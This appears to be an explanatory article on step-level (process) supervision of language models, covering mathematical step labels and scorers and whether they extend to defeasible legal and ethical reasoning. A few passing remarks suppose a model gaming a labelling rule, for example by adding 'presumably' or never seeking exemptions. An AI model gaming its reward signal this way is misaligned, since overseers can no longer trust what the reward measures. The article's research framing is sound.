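# Can step-level supervision extend to informal reasoning in law, policy and ethics?

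## How step-level supervision works in mathematics

Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, is a method of training language models, or of choosing among their answers, that uses feedback on each step of the reasoning. The more common method, outcome supervision, uses feedback only on the final answer or on the response as a whole. Researchers developed step-level supervision on mathematics problems, which a language model solves by writing a series of short steps, each building on the ones before, until it reaches an answer. In mathematics a step is usually right or wrong, and a competent reader can usually tell which. In law, policy and ethics, most steps support their conclusions well, but further information could still overturn them, and how far the method extends to these fields is an open question.

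A small problem shows the difference between the two kinds of feedback. A lawn is 3 metres wide and twice as long as it is wide, and turf costs £2 a square metre. What does the turf cost? Suppose a model writes:

1. The length is 2 × 3 = 6 metres.
2. The area is 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18 square metres.
3. The turf costs 18 × 2 = £36.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. It adds up the sides, which gives the perimeter instead of the area, and the two happen to be the same number for a 3-by-6 rectangle. For a lawn 4 metres wide and 8 metres long, the same method would give 24 instead of 32. Outcome supervision marks the whole solution correct, including the mistake, while step-level supervision marks step 1 correct and step 2 wrong.

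Harder problems produce more of these lucky answers. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 51.8% on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Newer models will have different rates, but a training signal based only on final answers cannot detect any of these errors.

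### Steps and scores

A written solution has no fixed boundaries between steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, dealt with this by training their model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models and found that some had blank lines throughout, while others put several steps in one paragraph. They used another language model to reinsert the breaks at more even intervals, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

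Once there are steps, a second model can learn to score them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact definitions. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole response x and returns one number, p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model, or step scorer, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each step:

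p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_{t−1}], x_t)

Here x_t is the step being judged. Its score depends only on the question, the earlier steps and x_t itself.

Training needs a label y for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If the scorer gives a step the score r, its loss on that step is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], and training adjusts the scorer to reduce the sum of these losses. On the faulty step 2, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for a score of 0.1. Outcome reward models learn from the same kind of loss. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their training usually gives every word of the response the same label as the final answer. In the lawn example, every word of step 2 would be labelled "correct".

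### Where the labels come from

The first large set of step labels came from people. According to Lightman and colleagues, a team led by Jonathan Uesato had compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer in 2022, using grade-school problems, and found that the two led to similar final accuracy. Lightman's group at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers saw one solution at a time and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions counted a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers therefore had to judge whether a step was reasonable and made progress, as well as whether it was correct.

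The labellers saw the final answer to each problem but not a worked solution, which might have tied them to one method. Before the main phase, they had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each had to contain an error the scorer had missed. After filtering, the dataset, PRM800K, held about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

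The step scorer picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It did better than both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. The outcome model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so the team also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They used their large step scorer in place of human labellers to mark identical sets of solutions, once step by step and once as a whole. Training on step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. The large step scorer also beat the outcome model on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%, though these questions are not far from the mathematics it was trained on.

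Human labels on that scale are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with automatic ones. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, the method has a model finish the solution several times from that step and compares each result with the reference answer, the answer already accepted as correct. If six of eight continuations reach the reference answer, the step's "soft" label is 0.75. Its "hard" label is 1, because a single success is enough. On 160 steps from grade-school problems that the team marked by hand, hard labels from four continuations matched the human marks 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, since each extra attempt gave a bad step another chance to lead to the right answer.

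In the lawn problem, any sensible continuation of step 2 multiplies 18 by £2 and arrives at £36, so the wrong step earns a perfect label. A sound first step on a hard problem can also get a zero if the model writing the continuations is too weak to finish. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such labels measure the chance of success from the current step, like a value function in reinforcement learning, rather than whether the step is correct.

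Zhang and colleagues also had a stronger language model, with 72 billion parameters, judge every step of each solution. They then trained the same small model on labels from each source and tested the results on ProcessBench. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a scorer that passes every step scores zero. Training on 860,000 solutions gave an F1 of 40.1 with continuation labels and 46.5 with the larger model's labels. Human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third as many samples. Keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the larger model agreed on the location of the error removed about 60% of the data, and training on the rest did as well as training on all the larger model's labels.

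Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a scorer without labels or reference answers. They take the probability that a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step, judge many solutions together, and train the scorer on the result. The scorer locates first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. But in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer that relied on large-scale step annotation still had the best overall score on ProcessBench.

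The newest source of labels is a proof checker. Continuation labels don't help with proofs, because a proof has no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A language model writes a proof as numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a line of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean while writing, so its natural mistakes stay in the proof. Lean then checks the code, and the first line that fails points to the first incorrect sentence. Because a line can fail over syntax even when the mathematics is correct, a second model reads the error message and classifies the failure. The team keeps only proofs whose first failure is mathematical. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

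The scorer that learns from these labels takes only the sentences as input. On 200 held-out proofs, training raised the share in which a small model labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model trained on PRM800K reached 60.3%. Four commercial models, given instructions but no special training, scored between 71.7% and 80.3%.

Lean checks each line of code exactly, but the resulting label on the sentence is less exact. Another model audited samples from the two largest classes of mathematical error without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each class. Many of those steps were probably correct, but their code had failed for formal reasons. The LeanPRM scorer also did worse than the PRM800K scorer on ProcessBench, 74.9 to 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is because their labels and ProcessBench follow different conventions,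 though they have not tested this directly. Their labels fault any step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench faults a gap only if it affects the validity of the solution. Labeling steps therefore requires someone to decide how much justification a step needs, even in mathematics.

### Stopping at the first error

Step 3 of the lawn solution multiplies 18 by 2 and gets 36. The arithmetic is right, but the 18 should not be there, so it is unclear whether the step counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for asking only where the earliest error falls. Lightman and colleagues had already stopped labelling at the first negative step, partly to limit costs and partly to simplify their comparison. On a wrong solution, both kinds of supervision then reveal that a mistake exists, and step-level supervision adds only its location. Zhang and colleagues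 drop the steps that follow the first error from the training data, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark them all incorrect.

The convention lets us use step scores to estimate the probability that each step is the first error. Suppose a scorer gives the three lawn steps 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. Under the formula that Gadetsky and colleagues use, the probability that the first error is at step 2 is the probability that step 1 is right times the probability that step 2 is wrong, or 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The probability of no error at all is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, about 0.26. A cruder rule, common in testing, takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error, which here is also step 2.

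### From step scores to a decision

To compare whole solutions, we have to combine each solution's step scores into one number. For example, we could compare the lawn solution with a slower, correct one whose five steps each score 0.80.

| Rule | Lawn solution (0.95, 0.30, 0.90) | Slower solution (five steps at 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.33 |
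| Last step | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. An average lets good steps make up for a bad one, so it overrates an argument that depends on every step. The product is the probability that all steps are correct. It penalises length, which is why the slower solution scores only slightly higher on it. Lightman and colleagues used the product and found that the minimum did almost as well, at 77.6% against 78.2%.

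Choosing by the last score picks the wrong solution here, but it is the right rule for some scorers. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best for scorers trained on continuation labels. Each score from such a scorer already predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and the last score is based on the most steps. A scorer used this way is close to an outcome reward model. For several open scorers, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

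The most common use of the combined score is to pick the highest-scoring of N sampled solutions. This is also the most common way to test a scorer, but it is misleading because only the final answer is checked. A scorer gets credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through bad working, so a scorer that catches the bad working can look worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with eight samples per problem, the ranking of label sources was nearly the reverse of their ranking on ProcessBench. Continuation labels came first with 65.9% and human labels came last with 64.9%, while a majority vote with no scorer beat both with 66.2%.

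The other use of step scorers is to supply rewards during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after every step, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues did not study this kind of training, though they favoured step-level supervision partly on safety grounds, because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), attributes most recent progress in mathematics and code to a simpler method, which rewards outcomes that pass automatic checks, such as comparing answers or running programs. Step scorers could help most where no such check exists,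 but their labels are also hardest to get there.

### What the method takes from mathematics

Step-level supervision relies on two features of mathematics. First, correctness is local, so a reader can judge the step "the area is 3 + 6 + 3 + 6" from the problem and the step before it. Second, correctness is stable, so no later step or new fact will make 2 × 3 = 6 a mistake. A scorer that reads only the steps so far depends on this stability, because later information could otherwise make its scores wrong.

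A step is also checkable, by recalculation if need be, and the problem as a whole usually has a reference answer. Continuation labels require that answer, and Lightman and colleagues used it to find convincing wrong solutions that were worth labelling. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on it too. Its method rewards a model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions and aims to improve its checking of steps as a by-product, but the supporting argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. LeanPRM shows that strong checkability can make up for a missing answer. Without either, step-level supervision has a much weaker basis. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that when models act through software tools, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and scorers have to estimate it from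 the eventual outcome.

Mathematical steps can be hard to check, even for experts with reference solutions like those who annotated ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed on the location of the first error, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept that contained an error, the first three experts had agreed on fewer than half.

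### Agreement beyond chance

Those figures measure raw agreement, which makes markers look more reliable than they are when most steps are correct. In PRM800K about 73% of steps are correct, so someone who marked every step correct without reading it would match nearly three-quarters of the labels.

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 steps. Each passes 90 and faults 10, and they give the same verdict on 84. Two raters who handed out passes at random at that rate would both pass a step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both fault it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

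κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here is only 0.11 because the raters rarely agree on which steps are wrong. They both pass 82 steps, both fault 2 and split on the other 16. Each rater found ten errors, but they share only two, and chance would have given them one. That overlap matters far more than the 84% agreement for training a scorer to find errors.

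Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For the 100 steps above, alpha is about 0.12.

Kappa can be much higher even when raw agreement is lower. In an earlier audit of LeanPRM, before the filtering by type of error, the auditing model gave the same overall verdict as the label on 78 of 99 proofs (79%). Because the labels split almost evenly between correct and incorrect proofs, the agreement expected by chance is only 51%, so kappa is about 0.57.

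## What makes a reasoning step defeasible

A mathematical step that is right stays right, whatever anyone writes after it. Much legal reasoning lacks this property. Suppose an ambulance crosses a public park on its way to a patient, someone asks whether the driver owes a penalty, and a model answers:

1. A by-law bans vehicles from the park.
2. An ambulance is a vehicle.
3. So the driver broke the by-law.
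4. But a statute exempts vehicles answering emergency calls.
5. So no penalty is due.

The answer is right and every line seems sensible, but step 4 introduces a piece of law that overturns step 3. Step 3 was a reasonable conclusion to draw from steps 1 and 2, which remain true. Philosophers call such a step defeasible and the information that overturns it a defeater.

### Defeasible steps and doubtful premises

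In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes deductive arguments from defeasible ones. Nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without rejecting at least one premise, but new information can force someone to withdraw the conclusion of a defeasible argument even if they still accept every premise. For example, a traveller who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a good reason to believe that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan in Australia would force the traveller to give up that belief, but not the premise that all the earlier swans were white.

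Logicians describe the same difference as one of monotonicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, premises that deductively entail a conclusion still entail it after any other premises are added. Defeasible support is nonmonotonic, so adding premises can remove a conclusion's support.

Doubt about a premise is different from defeasibility. If nobody is sure that the by-law is still in force, step 3 is uncertain, just as the calculated area of a lawn is uncertain if its owner measured it carelessly. In both cases a false premise would undermine the conclusion, and a labeller can attach the doubt to the step that states the premise. That isn't possible with the statute, because steps 1 and 2 are true both before and after it comes up. The weakness is in the inference from them to step 3.

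Law depends on defeasible reasoning. Pollock credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with introducing the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart used contracts as his example. Special circumstances such as fraud can defeat a claim that a contract exists, even when the facts meet the standard definition of one. A judge also has to decide on incomplete facts, since the two sides present only those they think worth presenting.

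### Toulmin's warrants and exceptions

Stephen Toulmin built on Hart's observations in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which breaks an argument into six parts. *Evaluating Arguments Based On Toulmin's Scheme* sets out in full Toulmin's own example, about a man called Harry. Step 3 of the ambulance answer fits the same six-part layout.

| Part | Toulmin's example | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Datum | Harry was born in Bermuda | The driver took an ambulance into the park |
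| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Anyone who drives a vehicle into the park breaks the by-law |
| Backing | The relevant statutes | The text of the by-law and the council's power to make it |
| Qualifier | Presumably | None |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The driver broke the by-law |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Unless the vehicle was answering an emergency call |

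The warrant authorises the move from datum to claim and so acts as a bridge, in Toulmin's phrase (quoted in *Toulmin's Warrants*, 2002). The rebuttal lists the circumstances in which the warrant does not authorise that move. Douglas Walton and others later catalogued common patterns of everyday inference as argumentation schemes, each with questions to check for such exceptions.

Step 3 has no qualifier. If the model had written "so, presumably, the driver broke the by-law", the sentence would have been hard to fault even after step 4, so part of the objection to step 3 is about its wording. But if a labelling rule excused any step containing "presumably", a model could satisfy it just by adding the word. Labellers would still have to decide whether the presumption was a good one.

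### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating a step, and illustrates them with the swans again. An ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater. It removes the reason to believe Herbert but is no evidence about the colour of swans, since Herbert may have been right by accident. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) gives another example, an object that looks red under a red light. The lighting removes the reason for thinking that the object is red, but it is no reason to think the object is some other colour, because red objects look red under red light too.

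The statute in step 4 could rebut step 3, undercut it, or do neither, depending on its wording. If it states that a driver on an emergency call commits no offence, it rebuts step 3 by supporting the opposite conclusion. If it states that park by-laws do not apply to emergency vehicles, it undercuts step 3 by removing the rule on which the step relied. If it waives only the fine, the driver still broke the by-law, so step 3 is true and the statute defeats only an unwritten further step from breach to penalty. The five-line answer is compatible with all three wordings, so a labeller would need the text of the statute to know whether it defeats step 3. The rest of this section assumes that it does.

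### Working out which arguments stand

Defeaters are themselves arguments, and other arguments can defeat them. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a way to work out which arguments survive, using only a list of them and a record of which attacks which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every argument that attacks it. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. If the list is finite, we can start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes. The result is the grounded extension, which contains the arguments that even a cautious reasoner should accept.

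Take three arguments about the ambulance:

- **A:** The by-law bans vehicles and an ambulance is a vehicle, so the driver broke the by-law.
- **B:** A statute exempts vehicles answering emergency calls, so the by-law does not apply to this driver.
- **C:** The hospital had cancelled the call before the ambulance reached the park, so the exemption does not cover it.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The calculation runs as follows:

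- F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C, while A and B each have an attacker that the empty set does nothing to stop.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process stops.

A and C stand, and B falls. Without C, the first round gives {B} and A falls. Suppose a fourth argument attacks C on the grounds that the driver had not yet heard about the cancellation and the exemption covers honest mistakes. Then B stands again and A falls. The status of A changes with each new argument, although steps 1 to 3 stay the same. Whether a step stands therefore depends on the whole set of arguments, not just on the step and its premises.

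Sometimes neither of two conflicting arguments wins. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension, which is the set of arguments a cautious reasoner accepts, is empty. A bolder reasoner may accept either argument but not both. Debates in policy and ethics can end the same way, and a labeller looking for the first wrong step may find none on either side.

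Defeat can also be partial. Pollock came to think that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still weaken it. In the simplest case, he subtracts the defeater's strength from the argument's, so an argument of strength 0.7 facing an opposing argument of strength 0.5 is left with 0.2. On this view, a step that survives an objection may still deserve a lower score.

More reasoning can change which arguments are defeated, even without new facts. Pollock notes that a reasoner who already has all the relevant information may later work out a previously unnoticed defeater. This may have happened in step 4. If the model learned about the statute in training, it gained no new information between steps 3 and 4 and only retrieved the statute one step later. A labeller who knows the statute may therefore judge step 3 careless, while one who doesn't will probably judge it sound.

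### Whether step 3 counts as an error

The first-error convention requires a verdict on step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind it. The paper calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. It also assumes that any continuation of a faulty opening is faulty, so a solution is correct only if every step is correct.

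Applying this definition to step 3 causes problems either way. If "follow" means "follow deductively", step 3 is an error, and so is every other defeasible step. If the labeller judges step 3 false in light of the statute, it is again the first error. Steps 4 and 5 then count as faulty too, although they correct step 3 and reach the right answer. A training set that leaves out everything after the first error, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, would omit the statute, which decides the case.

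The labeller could instead judge the argument after each step, using only what it contains so far. The argument is then sound through step 3, but step 4 defeats step 3's conclusion. If a later line reports that the hospital had cancelled the call, that conclusion holds again. Jia and colleagues' definition does not allow for an error that disappears when more steps are added.

Omissions cause a further problem, because Zheng and colleagues count a gap as an error if it affects a solution's validity. A shorter answer could share steps 1 to 3 of the five-step answer and then end "So a penalty is due." The missing statute makes the shorter answer invalid, and step 3 is a natural place to mark the error. In the five-step answer, step 4 supplies the statute, so step 3 is acceptable there, even though it and the steps before it are the same in both answers.

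A step scorer given only the question and the steps so far gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same score. At best, it can estimate how often such a step goes uncorrected, which makes its score a forecast of the rest of the answer, much as with continuation labels. Labellers could avoid the conflict by marking the last step of the shorter answer instead. But "a penalty is due" follows from step 3 about as well as step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so that label would fault the model for stopping before looking for exemptions.

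Step 3 would get different labels under different published rules. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to label steps in mathematics and shows it the later reasoning as well. The model is instructed to mark a step incorrect if the later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, such as a significant omission or misleading direction, so step 3 would probably fail. It would probably pass under *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about audio, which calls a step locally valid if it follows coherently from the context just before it and adds no unsupported observation or invalid inference.

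Marking step 3 incorrect makes the label depend on how the argument is presented as well as on its reasoning. The model could have made the same case with no defeated step by starting with the statute and then adding that the by-law bans all other vehicles. Pollock observes that the order of steps in a written argument is often irrelevant to its structure.

PRM800K's neutral label could fit step 3, since Lightman and colleagues allowed it for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. The label only postponed the decision, because the team still had to count neutral steps as good or bad when scoring solutions. In mathematics the choice hardly mattered, since with product scoring, counting neutral steps as bad instead of good lowered the scorer's performance by less than one percentage point. The choice could matter far more in a legal argument, where many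 of the important steps might be neutral.

Taking the minimum or the product of step scores adds a bias even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose the scorer judges each step only by whether it follows from what came before, and gives every step in both answers 0.9. The correct five-step answer and the wrong four-step one then have the same minimum, but the wrong answer has the higher product, 0.66 to 0.59. An extra step can never raise the minimum or the product of scores between 0 and 1, so neither rule can reward a model for going on to find the defeater.

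*Stop Summation* (2025) uses the minimum in reinforcement learning too. The training signal for each step is the lowest score from that step onwards. In its example from a real training run, the first incorrect step lost the most probability. If a scorer gave step 3 the lowest mark, this training would mainly discourage the model from writing step 3, whether or not it went on to mention the statute.

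### Chains and converging reasons

Using either the minimum or the product assumes that an argument fails if any step fails. If an argument has five steps and each holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. This assumes either that the steps fail independently or that each 0.9 is the probability that a step holds given that the earlier ones do. Without either assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.9, if they always do.

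Lawyers and policy analysts also give several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose a buyer wants to cancel the purchase of a boat and has three grounds: the seller misdescribed it, delivered it late and did not own it. Any one of these would be enough, and each has a 0.4 chance of succeeding in court. If the grounds succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

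1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 0.78

| | Five linked steps at 0.9 | Three separate grounds at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument succeeds, assuming independence | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Product of the scores | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The product gives the chance of winning on all three grounds, but the buyer does not need to win on all three. The minimum also penalises extra support. A fourth independent ground with a 0.1 chance of success would raise the buyer's chance of winning to 0.81 but cut the minimum to 0.1.

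*VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a step scorer for subjects beyond mathematics, considers combining step scores by taking the minimum, the average or the last step's score. The minimum and the average can never rate the buyer's case above its best single ground, but the last step's score can, because the scorer has all three grounds as input when it scores the conclusion. A high last-step score still gives little information about which grounds are good.

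The figure of 0.78 depends heavily on the three grounds being independent. Suppose they all rest on one witness, whom the court has a 0.5 chance of believing. If the court believes the witness, each ground independently has a 0.8 chance of succeeding. If not, all three fail. Each ground still has a 0.4 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 0.50. A list of separate step scores would not show that the grounds share a witness. The calculation also assumes that a reason counts in the same direction whatever else is true, which some moral philosophers deny.

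The minimum has a serious philosophical defence in Pollock's weakest link principle, under which an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference. He argues that multiplying probabilities would make long arguments useless. A hundred independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, have only a 0.37 chance of all being true, yet an engineer will readily calculate the size of a girder from a hundred measurements.

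However, the girder is a poor model for a chain of reasoning steps, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, while small errors in a few measurements may barely change the girder's size. Pollock also says explicitly that his degrees of justification are not probabilities, whereas a scorer trained on correct and incorrect labels tends to estimate probabilities.

The principle applies only within a single argument, so it also does not justify taking the minimum over a whole answer. When separate arguments support the same conclusion, Pollock uses the strongest, so the buyer's weak fourth ground would leave the strength at 0.4. He would not go above 0.4 merely because there are several arguments, because he doubts that separate reasons for a belief add up.

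If Brown says that a president has been assassinated and Smith says so too, the second report normally makes the claim more credible. But it would make the claim less credible in a community where people confirm each other's statements only when those statements are made up. The combined weight of the two reports therefore depends on facts about the community and can't be worked out from the weight of each report alone. Pollock grants that reasons for an action, unlike reasons for a belief, normally add up. Much of the argument in policy and ethics is about what to do, so a rule that ignores additional reasons fits those fields poorly.

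### Abandoned lines and contested premises

Models that reason at length about mathematics often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so their drafts, like legal reasoning, contain conclusions that they later withdraw. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested existing scorers on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the model had corrected. The best scorer's accuracy in judging the solutions fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second, and Math-Shepherd's fell from 79% to 27%.

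To address this, they label a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. They had a language model apply these rules and trained a scorer on 1.7 million of the resulting examples. On individual steps of mathematics solutions, the scorer reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing scorer.

Under these rules, steps 4 and 5 of the ambulance answer would stay in the training data with the label "correct", which is a clear improvement over stopping at the first error. But the rules do not determine whether step 3 was an error when the model wrote it. A wrong calculation is an error from the start, and anyone can find it by rechecking the line, but rechecking step 3 against steps 1 and 2 reveals no mistake.

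Jia and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a scorer could leave out the steps a model has withdrawn and judge only the rest. This would suit defeasible reasoning fairly well if models clearly marked the steps they withdrew. In the ambulance answer, the only sign of a withdrawal is the word "but", and it takes some legal knowledge to see which earlier step it affects.

Many steps in law, policy and ethics are also ordinary deductions from disputed premises. For example, someone might argue that punishments that do not deter crime are unjustified, that a particular punishment does not deter crime, and that it is therefore unjustified. The inference is valid, and a labeller can check it as strictly as a line of algebra. The dispute about deterrence belongs to the steps that state the premises.

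Even step 3 can take this form with an extra premise: the by-law forbids every vehicle that is not exempt, the ambulance is a vehicle, and it is not exempt, so the driver broke the by-law. The conclusion now follows deductively, but the statute shows that one of the premises is false.

Rewriting the argument this way makes supervision easier, because it puts the doubtful claim in a step of its own. But "it is not exempt" means that no exemption anywhere in the law applies, and people usually conclude this because nobody has found one. That inference is also defeasible, like concluding that there is no flight at noon because the timetable does not list one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about scientific laws: nobody can list all their exceptions, because some have not yet been discovered. A labeller could check the deduction with mathematical rigour, but the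 label on the extra premise would depend on how thoroughly someone had searched the statute book.

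## What a label on a defeasible step could mean

In the ambulance answer, step 3 concludes that the driver broke the by-law, and step 4 introduces a statute that exempts emergency calls. A labeller who marks step 3 "good" could mean at least five things: that it was reasonable when the model wrote it, that it holds up even against the statute, that it helped the model towards the right answer, that lawyers would endorse it, or that it does a job every legal answer has to do. A correct and useful line of algebra is good in all five senses, so labelling instructions in mathematics don't need to distinguish them.

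Some instructions outside mathematics mix them too. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, had annotators mark a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", a test that combines reasonableness and usefulness. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the final answer will be correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step separate labels for its correctness and for the chance of reaching the right answer.

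### Sound on the information so far

A step is "sound so far" if its premises are true and would give a reader who knew nothing else about the case good reason to accept its conclusion. Step 3 is sound so far because steps 1 and 2 are true and support it.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria that researchers apply to steps into four groups: groundedness (the step is true to the question and its sources), validity (it follows from earlier steps), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it helps to reach the right answer). Soundness, as used so far, combines groundedness with validity, and validity is the difficult part. In work on factual reasoning, some researchers call a step valid only if the earlier steps entail it, and others call it valid if it does not contradict them. Every defeasible step is invalid under the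 first definition, while the second accepts step 3 but would also accept "so the driver is left-handed". The labeller has to supply a usable standard somewhere between the two.

This meaning suits a scorer that reads only the steps so far, because nothing later can change the label. But a model could get full marks on every step by never looking for an exemption.

### Surviving the best available challenge

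Suppose the labeller first fixes the information to consider, such as the by-laws, the statutes and the facts on file. A step then survives if its argument is in the grounded extension, the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner accepts. Since the statute and the cancelled call each change whether step 3 survives, the label on that step is incomplete unless it records which information the labeller used.

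Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how much one missing rule can matter. They studied ordered lists of rules that allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The first matching rule decides, so an early rule can act as an exception to a later one. The features combine into 124,416 situations, few enough for a program to check every one. Deleting a single rule changed the decision in between 2.3% and 10.1% of situations, depending on the rule. A labeller who has missed the exemption for emergency calls is also working with a rule missing, but can't calculate how often the labels will be wrong without the full list of rules.

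### Raising the chance of an accepted conclusion

Let V_t be the probability that a particular model, continuing from the end of step t, reaches the accepted answer. Step t counts as good if V_t is greater than V_{t−1}, and bad if it is lower. Suppose the accepted answer is "no penalty is due", and the model reaches it in seven of ten continuations from step 2 but only five of ten from step 3, because some continuations stop once they have found a breach. Step 3 then counts as bad, and step 4 counts as good because it raises the probability again.

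Math-Shepherd-style continuation labels use the level V_t instead of the change. Under their "hard" rule, which requires only one successful continuation, step 3 would pass. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the change. It proves that a model's advantage function, which measures how much better a step does than the model's average next step, can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas using the level can lead to worse results.

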